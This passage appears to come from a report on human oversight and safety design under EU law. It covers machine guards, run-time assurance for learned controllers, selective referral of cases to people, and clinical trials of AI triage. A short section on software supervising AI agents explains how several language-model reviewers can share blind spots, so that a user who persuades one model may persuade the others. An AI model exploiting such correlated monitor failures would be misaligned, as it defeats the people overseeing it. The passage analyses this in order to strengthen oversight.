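According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most AI agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. Many providers can therefore choose these limits freely. For a high-risk agent, such limits would be a natural way to provide the built-in constraints that Recital 73 calls for.

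### Keeping people away from the hazard

If a machine has to be fast and strong, the manufacturer can put a barrier around it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires fixed guards that open only with tools. Where people often need access to moving transmission parts, such as belts and gears, the manufacturer must use a movable guard with an interlock, which stops the machine when the guard opens and prevents a restart until the guard closes. If a part takes so long to stop that someone could reach it while it is still turning, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed.

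A scanner or light curtain, which detects a person without a physical barrier, must prevent people from reaching parts that are moving. If a component of the device fails or is missing, the machine must stop or be unable to start. A broken scanner therefore interrupts production, but the protection works even if nobody notices the fault.

Barriers cause problems when someone has to get behind them. For example, a technician clearing a jam may need to see the machine move with its guard open. For such work, the Regulation requires a selector that disables all other operating modes. Dangerous movements may then occur only while the technician holds down a control and only under reduced risk, such as at low speed. Touching a sensor must not set anything in motion. If the manufacturer can't meet all these conditions together, it must make the work area safe in another way.

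A closed gate can also shut someone in. The operator must be able to make sure from the controls that the danger zone is empty, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while a person is inside. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, early enough for people to get out or stop it from starting.

### How far the cart travels before it stops

A fence around the whole warehouse would keep out the people who pick goods there, so the cart needs a scanner that moves with it. Whether the scanner protects anyone depends on the stopping distance. If the cart moves at speed *v*, the scanner and controls take time *t* to react, and the brakes slow the cart at rate *a*, then:

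stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the cart travels 0.4 metres before it brakes and 1.33 metres while braking, or about 1.7 metres in total. If a person appears 3 metres ahead and stands still, the cart stops with almost 1.3 metres to spare.

Small changes in the assumptions use up that margin:

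| Situation | Distance needed | Are 3 metres enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, person standing still | 1.7 m | Yes |
| Wet floor that halves the braking | 3.1 m | No |
| Person walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s | 4.2 m | No |
| No scanner, and a supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to press stop | 4.3 m | No |

The third row includes the 2.5 metres that the person walks while the cart is stopping. The walking speed comes from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), which used it for a robot arm. If the person doesn't react, they and the cart collide after about a second, while the cart is still moving at almost 0.9 metres per second.

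Shelving can also hide people until they are close. If someone steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the cart hits them at about 0.8 metres per second, even though the scanner and brakes work. The manufacturer can solve this by slowing the cart to 1.4 metres per second near corners, so that it stops within 0.9 metres.

### Needless stops and the temptation to bypass them

If a cautious manufacturer makes the scanner's field very large, the cart will stop for everyone who walks past. Parma and colleagues measured how much such caution can slow work. They simulated a robot arm moving objects for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, near a person whose movements they had recorded. With a standard monitor, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed, the arm completed 41 rounds. With a controller that also used the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between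 them during braking, it completed 789.

In a test with a real arm, the faster controller sometimes couldn't reverse the arm quickly enough, so the arm was still moving towards the person when the separation was already below the permitted minimum. The researchers suggest a larger safety margin for such cases, which would probably reduce the speed gain.

A worker who waits six minutes for a 19-second job has a reason to prop a gate open or cover a sensor. Under the Machinery Regulation, protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and the manufacturer has to consider foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer that knows its scanner often stops the cart for no reason would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen workers taping over the lens. Tamper-proof screws help prevent bypassing, but reducing false stops removes workers' reason to try it.

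### Checking a learned controller while it runs

A scanner can stop the cart for an obstacle, but a neural network that steers badly could also drive it off a loading dock. Testing every situation is impossible, and complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). Engineers can instead use run-time assurance, in which they leave the learned controller unverified and put a simpler system around it that they can verify.

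In the most common design, the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between the learned controller and a simpler backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a version with several backups, which goes through these steps 20 times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a speed and a turning rate.
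2. The decision module predicts where the robot would be after carrying out that action for a short time.
3. It checks whether at least one backup could still recover from there without breaking the safety limit. For this it uses regions that the engineers calculated in advance.
4. If a backup could recover, the robot carries out the action, and the module stores which backup it was.
5. If no backup could recover, the module discards the action and the backup it stored last takes control.
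6. While a backup is in control, the module checks whether the robot is safely back near its path. If it is, the learned controller takes over again. Otherwise the backup continues, or a different one takes over if it would recover faster.

Let *R* be the set of states from which a backup can recover, and let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state that follows when the robot takes action *u* in state *x*. The module allows *u* only if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*. If the robot starts in *R*, every permitted action keeps it there, however poor the learned controller is. When the module rejects an action, the robot is still in *R*, so a backup can take over.

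The manufacturer now has to prove that the sensors, the decision module, the backup and the brakes meet the reliability required of the safety function. The neural network can remain a black box as long as it can't bypass them.

### An experiment with a delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their design on a wheeled parcel-delivery robot that travels along pavements and was not allowed to stray more than 1 metre from its path. They made the main controller steer the wrong way and checked whether the backups caught the error. In 4,000 simulated runs, looking ahead one control cycle (0.05 seconds) was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres.

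The real robot behaved differently. The table adds up the results for three circular tracks and three combinations of backups.

| Look-ahead | Times a backup took over | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof and the simulation used the same equations, which left out the real robot's wheel slip and motor delays. The researchers compensated by making the system look further ahead, but they found how far by trial. The safety of the real robot therefore rests on testing as well as proof. Seventy interventions without a breach are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level and assuming that the interventions were independent. A manufacturer would need a far lower rate for a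 cart that can crush someone.

The team then let a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot, steer along an urban test track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, excluding the start and end of the track. The backups took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. This shows that such a monitor need not interfere much when the learned controller is good, although three runs are too few to show how well the monitor handles rare errors.

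### What a monitor can't detect

A monitor can act only on what its sensors measure. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover whose monitor relied on lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Only the neural network used the camera, because lighting affects images and distances estimated from them are less accurate. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. A person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

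When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, and the monitor kept the rover's speed within the limits for each zone. The monitor ran separately from the network and had no internet access.

However, the software ignored everything above the rover's own height of half a metre. That was reasonable in an empty corridor, but on a cart with a tall load, the load could hit a low beam. The researchers also kept the side zones small, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They accepted small zones because the network normally drove the rover at no more than 1 metre per second. If someone later installs a faster network, the zones may no longer be large enough.

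Adding a second neural network as the monitor protects less than adding an independent component would, because learned components can share the same faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. If both networks learned from daytime images, both may miss a worker in dark clothing at night. A laser that reacts to any solid object fails in other situations, such as when dust covers its lens.

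The engineers must also be able to define the hazard. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing safety filters mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. A cart with such a filter could avoid every collision and still run out of battery in front of a fire exit. The manufacturer can add a battery rule once it has thought of the problem, but the filter won't identify missing rules.

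### When stopping is dangerous

Standing still is usually the safe state for the cart, but not if its wheel is on someone's foot. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load if a safety function cuts the power. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent a machine from dropping what it holds, including when the power fails, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. For the crane, the safe state could be to keep the magnet on, with a battery powering it until someone lowers the load.

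Traffic makes the problem harder because a car that stops in a tunnel to avoid an accident may cause one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires fully automated vehicles to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre" after an accident, when they reach the limits of the conditions they were designed for, or when a failure prevents them from driving properly. Passengers can also request one.

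During the manoeuvre, the vehicle has to warn its occupants and other road users and stop in "the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure. At that limit, stopping from 50 kilometres per hour takes at least 24 metres and 3.5 seconds. But if the safest place is a lay-by 300 metres away, the vehicle has to keep driving with a fault. The manufacturer then needs enough spare capacity in the sensors, steering and brakes, which can cost far more than a function that only stops the vehicle.

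Under the Regulation, the manufacturer works out which place is safest, subject to the approval authority's assessment. After the stop, the vehicle may drive on only when its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. If it has stopped in a bad place, an operator on board or at a remote centre can request a move to a better one at up to 6 kilometres per hour, but doesn't drive the vehicle. Human help comes mainly after the dangerous moment, so nobody has to react within seconds. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly here, because vehicle approval law, like machinery law, is in Section B of the Act's Annex I.

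*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules in March 2026 for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at up to 30 kilometres per hour and must stop immediately if the system recognises misuse or damage. A car that appears to have left its permitted area only because of a brief positioning error may continue once the system has confirmed its position. This exception avoids needless stops that would block the car park.

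In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No 185 on the approval of automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

Stopping a software agent can also be unsafe. If an agent halts halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some records may exist twice and others not at all. The provider can avoid this by having the agent work on a copy and switch over only when the copy is complete. Stopping before the switch then leaves the original untouched.

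### Why unfair decisions seldom have a safe state

A tool that decides on welfare benefits can't simply stop, because people who need money would have to wait. Rejecting every doubtful claim would harm people who are entitled to the benefit, and approving every one may be unlawful. Sometimes a default can protect the claimant, such as continuing an existing payment until an official has decided. Recruitment tools rarely have such a default, because a shortlist place given to one applicant is no longer available to another.

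Unfairness is also hard to detect in time. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for a job, four of them are over 55, and the recruiter reads the top ten files. Even a fair ranking would leave all four out of the top ten about 65 per cent of the time. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this happened would mostly raise false alarms. It would have to combine results from many vacancies to find a pattern, and by then many applicants would already have received rejections.

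Limiting what the tool can do still helps. A provider can withhold applicants' ages, although other details such as graduation dates may reveal them. It can also prevent the tool from sending rejections, so that a low rank can be reversed for a while. Referring uncertain cases to a person is often the closest substitute for a safe state, but the result then depends on that person's judgement.

### Software that supervises other software

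When an AI system produces more outputs than people can check, providers may have other software supervise it. This software can apply a simple rule, such as the price floor for the vending machine, or use another AI model to judge whether an action makes sense. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a check of the second kind for changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. A gate blocks any change that hasn't gone through the approval procedure, but the judgement about whether the change is correct remains probabilistic.

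Using several AI reviewers reduces the risk only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same harmful change once in 1,000. But if half of the changes each reviewer misses are of a kind that none of them can detect, all three miss about 5 per cent, or 50 times as many. The vending machine's AI "CEO" is an example of this risk, because a customer who can talk one language model into a discount may be able to persuade another. A provider would do better to combine an AI reviewer with fixed limits than to add more reviewers of the same kind.

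Automated supervision is unlikely to count as human oversight by itself, however reliable the software, because Recital 73, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "natural persons" who oversee the system. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. A program that checks 10,000 outputs a day and sends 20 suspicious ones to a person could therefore be part of an oversight measure, provided the person can investigate those cases, look at other outputs and stop the system.

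The same program without the person would be a risk control under Article 9. It could still justify less frequent human checks, but the provider would have to show how many harmful outputs the program misses, since a person would rarely see them.

Participants discuss this question in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a thread on Futurium, a discussion platform run by the European Commission. Their comments have no official standing but set out the disagreement well. Remy Wehrung expects companies to use AI agents to monitor compliance and argues that people may not have to perform every oversight activity themselves. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that such monitoring can confirm that an oversight step took place but can't supply the person's reasons if nobody recorded them.

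Both points are compatible with Article 14 if the software supports the overseer instead of replacing them. Software can also record some of the evidence better than a person can. Royce Priem, a third participant, points out that nobody can reconstruct later whether an action was still reversible when the person intervened. The system has to record that at the time. For the purchasing agent, the system could log when the order was due to go out, when the employee opened it and whether the cancel button still worked.

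## Systems that decide clear cases and refer uncertain ones to a person

An office that checks every output of a benefits tool spends most of its time on claims the tool gets right. The office can instead let the tool decide the clear claims and send the doubtful ones to an official, a design that computer scientists call selective prediction. If officials have 200 hours for 10,000 claims, they can spend 72 seconds on each. If they see only 2,000, they can spend six minutes on each, but nobody looks at the other 8,000 before the decisions take effect.

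### How many errors remain

For each claim, the model produces an answer and a confidence score, such as 0.97. If the score reaches a set confidence threshold, the system decides the claim automatically. Otherwise, it refers the claim to a person. Coverage is the share of claims that the system decides automatically, and the automatic error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

Every case takes one of the two routes, so:

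total error = coverage × automatic error + (1 − coverage) × human error on referred cases

Suppose, for illustration, that the model alone would make 500 errors in 10,000 claims. With a threshold, it decides 8,000 claims and makes 80 errors, a rate of 1 per cent. Officials decide the other 2,000 and get 10 per cent of them wrong, which adds 200 errors. The total is 280 errors, or 2.8 per cent of all claims. If the officials get 15 per cent wrong, the total rises to 380.

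The model alone would have made 420 errors on the 2,000 referred claims, or 21 per cent. Referral therefore reduces errors only if officials make errors on fewer than 21 per cent of them. If officials see the model's suggested answer and tend to follow it even when it's wrong, their error rate moves towards the model's.

Providers can easily underestimate human error in these systems, because officials who rarely err on an ordinary mix of claims may err often when they see only hard ones. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) expect a similar problem in radiology. If software removes the normal X-rays, the remaining work is more tiring, and radiologists may lose their sense of what a normal image looks like. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal images back in.

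Moving the threshold changes all the terms of the formula at once. In this table, also illustrative, officials always have the same total time:

| Threshold | Automatic decisions | Errors among them | Referred claims | Human errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 400 (8%) | 420 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 280 |
| Low | 9,500 | 340 | 500 | 75 (15%) | 415 |

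The high threshold gives the worst result, even though it looks cautious, because it sends officials many claims that the model handles better than they do when rushed.

The formula also counts every error equally, although wrongly refusing a family's rent support is worse than overpaying someone by €20. A provider can calculate each kind of error separately and treat approvals and refusals differently, for example by letting the tool approve clear claims by itself but refer every possible refusal to a person.

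### Calibrated confidence scores

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. About 90 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.9, for example, should be correct. The provider can check this on test cases and correct the scores, converting 0.9 to 0.8 if only 80 per cent of those answers are right.

Calibration doesn't make a model good at separating easy cases from hard ones. A model that gives every claim a score of 0.95 and is right 95 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which claims to refer.

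If the scores are informative as well as calibrated, the provider can derive a threshold from costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs €500, a review costs €10 and officials err on 10 per cent of referred claims. On average, referring a claim then costs €10 + 0.10 × €500 = €60, and deciding it automatically costs (1 − score) × €500. Automatic decisions are therefore cheaper when the score is above 0.88.

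Some products don't provide a score for the answer the user needs. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* describes a test of software that scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100 but isn't designed to identify normal X-rays. The researchers subtracted the highest abnormality score from 100 and called the result "normality". An X-ray with a highest score of 7 gets a normality score of 93, but this isn't a 93 per cent chance of being normal. Only test data can show how many abnormal X-rays score above a given normality threshold.

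### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the model's scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose a provider has 999 past claims with known correct answers, none of which it used to train the model, and accepts an error rate of 5 per cent. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each past claim, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high result means the model did badly.
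2. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes number ⌈(*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*)⌉, where *n* is the number of past claims, *α* is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is number 950. Call its value *q*.
3. For a new claim, it keeps every possible answer whose result is no higher than *q*.
4. If exactly one answer remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise, an official does.

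The answers kept include the correct one with a guaranteed probability of at least 1 − *α*, here 95 per cent. This guarantee holds for any model, but with a poor model more than one answer remains more often, so the system refers more claims to a person.

The method assumes that the new claim and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This is true if they are drawn at random from the same pool. If the office calibrates the system on claims from employees and then uses it on claims from the self-employed, the guarantee no longer holds.

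The 95 per cent also applies to all claims together, including those referred to a person, so the rate can be lower for the claims the system decides. Suppose the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", and the system keeps both for 2,000 of 10,000 claims and exactly one for the rest. It refers the 2,000 and decides the other 8,000. The correct answer is always among the two kept for the 2,000, so all the errors fall on the 8,000. If the overall error rate is 5 per cent, there are 500 errors, which is 6.25 per cent of the automatic decisions. A provider that advertised "95 per cent guaranteed" for those decisions would be wrong.

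The provider can also set a threshold first and then test it on fresh cases, which fits the AI Act's rule that providers define their thresholds before testing. If 8,000 automatic decisions in the test contain 80 errors, the true error rate is below about 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This test also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases.

### Learning when to refer

A confidence threshold does not account for whether an official would be more accurate than the model. Suppose the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a complicated self-employment claim, but officials are right about such claims only 60 per cent of the time. On a claim with a handwritten letter, the model has a 90 per cent chance of being right and an official has a 98 per cent chance. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the system refers the first claim to an official and decides the second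 itself, even though the model is more likely to be right about the first and the official about the second.

Learning-to-defer methods use past human decisions as well as correct answers. They train the system to estimate whether it or a person is more likely to be right about a case, and to refer the case when the person is. The provider needs cases that people decided independently and for which someone later established the correct answer. Many offices have few of these, because most approved claims are never investigated again.

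The system also learns how well particular people perform under particular conditions. If experienced officials leave or the daily caseload doubles, it may keep referring claims that officials now handle worse than the model does. The provider therefore has to update the data on people as well as on the model.

### Where referral fails

Changes in the data can make a model wrong without making it less confident. If the rules on rent support change, for instance, a benefits tool may keep applying the old ones with a confidence score of 0.99. Updating the model can also change who gets referred. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography program. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. Despite this improvement,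 a clinic that uses the score to choose which images get a second reader has to test its threshold again after an update.

When the system is confident but wrong, it decides the case itself, so the person who could correct the error never sees it. A well-forged payslip may score higher than a genuine one with a coffee stain. Raising the threshold slightly won't help, so the office needs independent rules or a random check of automatic decisions. In the example with 80 errors in 8,000 decisions, a random sample of 400 would contain about four errors.

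As with the CV-ranking tool, a low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 7,000 of the 8,000 automatic decisions concern native speakers and contain 35 errors, while the other 1,000 contain 45. The error rate is then 0.5 per cent for native speakers and 4.5 per cent for everyone else, but 1 per cent overall. In chest imaging, Nash and colleagues cite studies that found lower sensitivity in minority ethnic groups, meaning that the software missed a larger share of their abnormalities.

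Raising the threshold for the second group may reduce its errors, but if the system then refers 40 per cent of that group's claims and 10 per cent of everyone else's, its members wait longer for money and face more scrutiny. A provider should therefore measure errors, referral rates and waiting times for each group. It can also calibrate conformal prediction separately for each group, if it has enough cases.

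### The MASAI trial: one reader or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could decide which mammograms need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's screening results. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI.

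In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists looked at the images without these marks before switching them on. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which went to standard reading.

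The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
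|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 per cent fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

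The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers than with standard reading. The measured rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This shows that AI-supported screening isn't much worse than standard reading on this measure, but the trial doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effects of the marks and visible scores. All readings took place at one centre, with mostly experienced radiologists, one type of mammography machine and one AI program.

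An earlier analysis of the trial, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, shows how well the score separated low-risk women from high-risk ones:

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 |

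Radiologists read about 5,000 examinations in the lowest group for each cancer found. If the software had cleared that group without a radiologist, radiologists would have had three-quarters fewer examinations to read, but screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers found. Software that analyses only the image also can't take into account symptoms that women report, such as a lump. Such symptoms were the basis for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

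MASAI had a coverage of zero in the formula because a radiologist read every mammogram before the woman got a result. This was a human-in-the-loop arrangement in which the AI influenced only how much human attention each image received. The radiologists also disagreed with the software. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women the software placed in that group.

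This is good evidence that the radiologists could override the software when it overestimated risk, an ability that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. The evidence is weaker for low scores. A single radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully. Lång and colleagues deliberately used the score to influence radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms when the risk was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. They also warn that over-reliance could grow with time. A provider that copies the design should therefore test whether radiologists still notice visible cancers that the software has scored as low-risk.

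### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays as normal when its confidence is high and leaves the rest to radiologists. Sectra (2026), the Swedish company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, says ChestLink was the first product for autonomous chest X-ray analysis with a CE certificate in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices.

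In a 2023 Danish study of 1,529 patients, 1,100 had abnormal X-rays and 429 had normal ones, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. AuntMinnie reported that ChestLink could have removed up to 28 per cent of the normal X-rays from the radiologists' list, and that the researchers found no major mistake. That is at most about 120 X-rays, or 8 per cent of the whole sample, which is too few to rule out serious mistakes at a rate of one in 100.

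Two larger British evaluations give a better idea of rare errors. Sonam Vadera and colleagues compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays, as AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a different product, Annalise, at five hospital sites for a year without letting its results affect patients' care.

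| | ChestLink | Annalise |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 82,761 | 63,083 |
| Called normal by the software | 9,821 (12%) | 12,422 (20%) |
| Clinically significant misses | 15 | 31 |
| Misses per 1,000 X-rays called normal | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The last row gives the automatic error rate for serious misses. Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05 per cent, but they divide the 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays, including the 80 per cent that the software would have left to a radiologist. Among the X-rays the software called normal, the rate is 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. A hospital should use the second figure to estimate the risk of automatic reports.

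Radiologists also miss findings. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes an evaluation that found clinically relevant misses in 0.1 per cent of X-rays that already had a report. This figure doesn't show that radiologists are safer than the software, because it covers all X-rays and counts only the misses that another AI program pointed out. A fair comparison would give radiologists and the software the same X-rays and check both against later diagnoses.

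The strict threshold also limits the time saved. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for autonomous use detected over 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28 to 67 per cent of the normal ones. Oxipit advertises automating "up to 40%" of reporting, compared with 12 per cent in the British evaluation. The share that can be automated depends heavily on the patients. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Normal X-rays will be more common among people having such check-ups than among emergency department patients.

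### Human oversight of the automatic reports

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained a similar certificate for mammograms in organised screening, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports. Its main published study compared 260,739 AI-supported readings with ordinary ones and found more cancers with AI. Because radiologists still read the images, the study, like MASAI, doesn't show how many cancers screening would miss if nobody read the mammograms the AI cleared.

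Vara relies on a second system that monitors each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate. If the figures fall outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. The company argues that the AI Act requires a human "on the loop" and that this system guarantees this oversight. But monitoring software probably doesn't count as human oversight unless someone at the site can act on its warnings.

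The warnings can also come late, since a missed breast cancer may not become apparent for up to two years. The monitor therefore has to rely on earlier signs, such as a sudden rise in the share of images the software clears. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists also read a random selection of X-rays that the software called normal. Such audits have to be large to detect rare misses. If 1.5 in 1,000 automatic reports contain a serious miss, a sample of 500 has a 47 per cent chance of containing none. Even if the miss rate doubled, that chance would still be 22 per cent.

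Article 14 also calls, where appropriate, for someone who can disregard or reverse a particular report. The doctor who ordered the X-ray can provide part of this protection, because the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose lets that doctor ask a radiologist to read the image. They give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. For this to work, the report has to state that no radiologist has seen the image. Monitoring and audits would deal with errors that the doctor has no reason to suspect.

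A CE certificate also doesn't override national rules on medical practice. Nash and colleagues conclude that British radiation rules currently prohibit autonomous reporting because a human must sign the final report. Vara's customers likewise need screening guidelines that allow automatic clearance. Where the law allows automatic clearance, the hospital still needs enough radiologists to take over when someone stops the system. If the software clears 20 per cent of 100,000 X-rays a year, stopping it gives radiologists almost 400 more X-rays to read each week. A hospital that has cut its staff to match the lower workload may have nobody to read them.

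## Choosing when and how a person oversees the system

Referral determines which outputs reach a person. The provider must also decide whether that person acts before an output takes effect, while the system is running or afterwards, and what the person can do about a bad output. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, gives a sequence of steps for making this choice, three categories of oversight measure and four ways to intervene.

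### The selection steps in the draft standard

DIN's contents list shows the steps and their order but not the requirements under each step, and the drafters don't appear to have published any commentary. The examples in the last column are therefore illustrations, not requirements of the draft.

| Clause | Heading | What it could mean for the warehouse cart |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1 | Identification of risk scenarios | Treat a person stepping into the aisle, a blocked route and a recurring fault as separate scenarios |
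| 5.2.2 | Reaction timeframe | Work out how long someone has to intervene in each |
| 5.2.3 | Selection and documentation of measures | Choose a measure that fits into that time, and record the reasons |
| 5.2.4 | Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Find other protection where no supervisor could be fast enough |
| 5.2.5 | Overload and conflict | Check whether one supervisor can handle all the alerts, and which task comes first |
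| 5.2.6 | Review of oversight assignments | Check again when the warehouse adds carts or the software changes |

The reaction timeframe is the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the last moment at which intervention still prevents harm. Everything that happens between the sign and the system's response has to fit into it:

delay until the sign reaches the person + time to notice, decide and act + delay until the command reaches the system + time the system needs to respond ≤ reaction timeframe

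The provider has to set a separate reaction timeframe for each scenario, because a supervisor of the same cart may have less than a second to react in one and half an hour in another. The provider also has to identify a sign that someone can detect. If a fault shows no sign until the cart hits something, the reaction timeframe is zero, however long the fault has existed.

Clause 5.2.4 is relevant to the dispute over whether strong design measures can replace live oversight. Its heading implies that real-time intervention is sometimes technically impossible, which fits the flexible reading of Article 14 better than the strict one. But the clause doesn't settle the dispute, because a standard can't change the law and the clause may still require another form of oversight in such cases.

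Overload is easy to underestimate because alerts can queue even when the total work fits within the hour. Suppose a supervisor receives 15 alerts an hour at random times and needs three minutes for each. That is 45 minutes of work, but three in four alerts will arrive while the supervisor is still dealing with an earlier one. If alerts must be answered within two minutes, the supervisor will often miss that limit. The manufacturer could limit the number of carts per supervisor, reduce needless alerts or make each cart wait safely until someone is free. Conflict could mean that two supervisors give one cart opposite orders, or that one supervisor has to choose between a blocked fire exit and a cart that has dropped its load.

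*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is unclear how often companies should re-evaluate oversight, or whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a new assessment. Reviews held only on fixed dates would catch the most important changes too late. For example, if a warehouse doubles its fleet in March, a December review comes nine months after the change.

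### Review, alerts and continuous monitoring

The draft's three categories differ mainly in what brings a problem to a person's attention.

In retrospective review, a person examines outputs or records after the event. This suits harm that is slow to develop or reversible, and errors that show up only across many cases. The product has to keep usable records and help the reviewer choose what to examine, for example by drawing a random sample.

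In alert-triggered intervention, the person does other work until the system alerts them. This suits rare problems that the system can detect and that leave the person at least a few minutes to respond. The alert should include enough information for a decision, since a bare code such as "error 47" leaves the person to find out what went wrong. The person gets no alert about problems the system misses, so the provider needs to know the miss rate as well as how quickly people respond.

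In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system while it runs. This makes sense when a person can detect signs that the software can't, and when the process is slow enough to correct. It requires the most attention, and for machinery it conflicts with the principle of avoiding monitoring that demands long concentration. It therefore works best for limited periods. An engineer could watch the water network's pumps for the first few hours after a software update, then rely on alerts once the new version has run normally.

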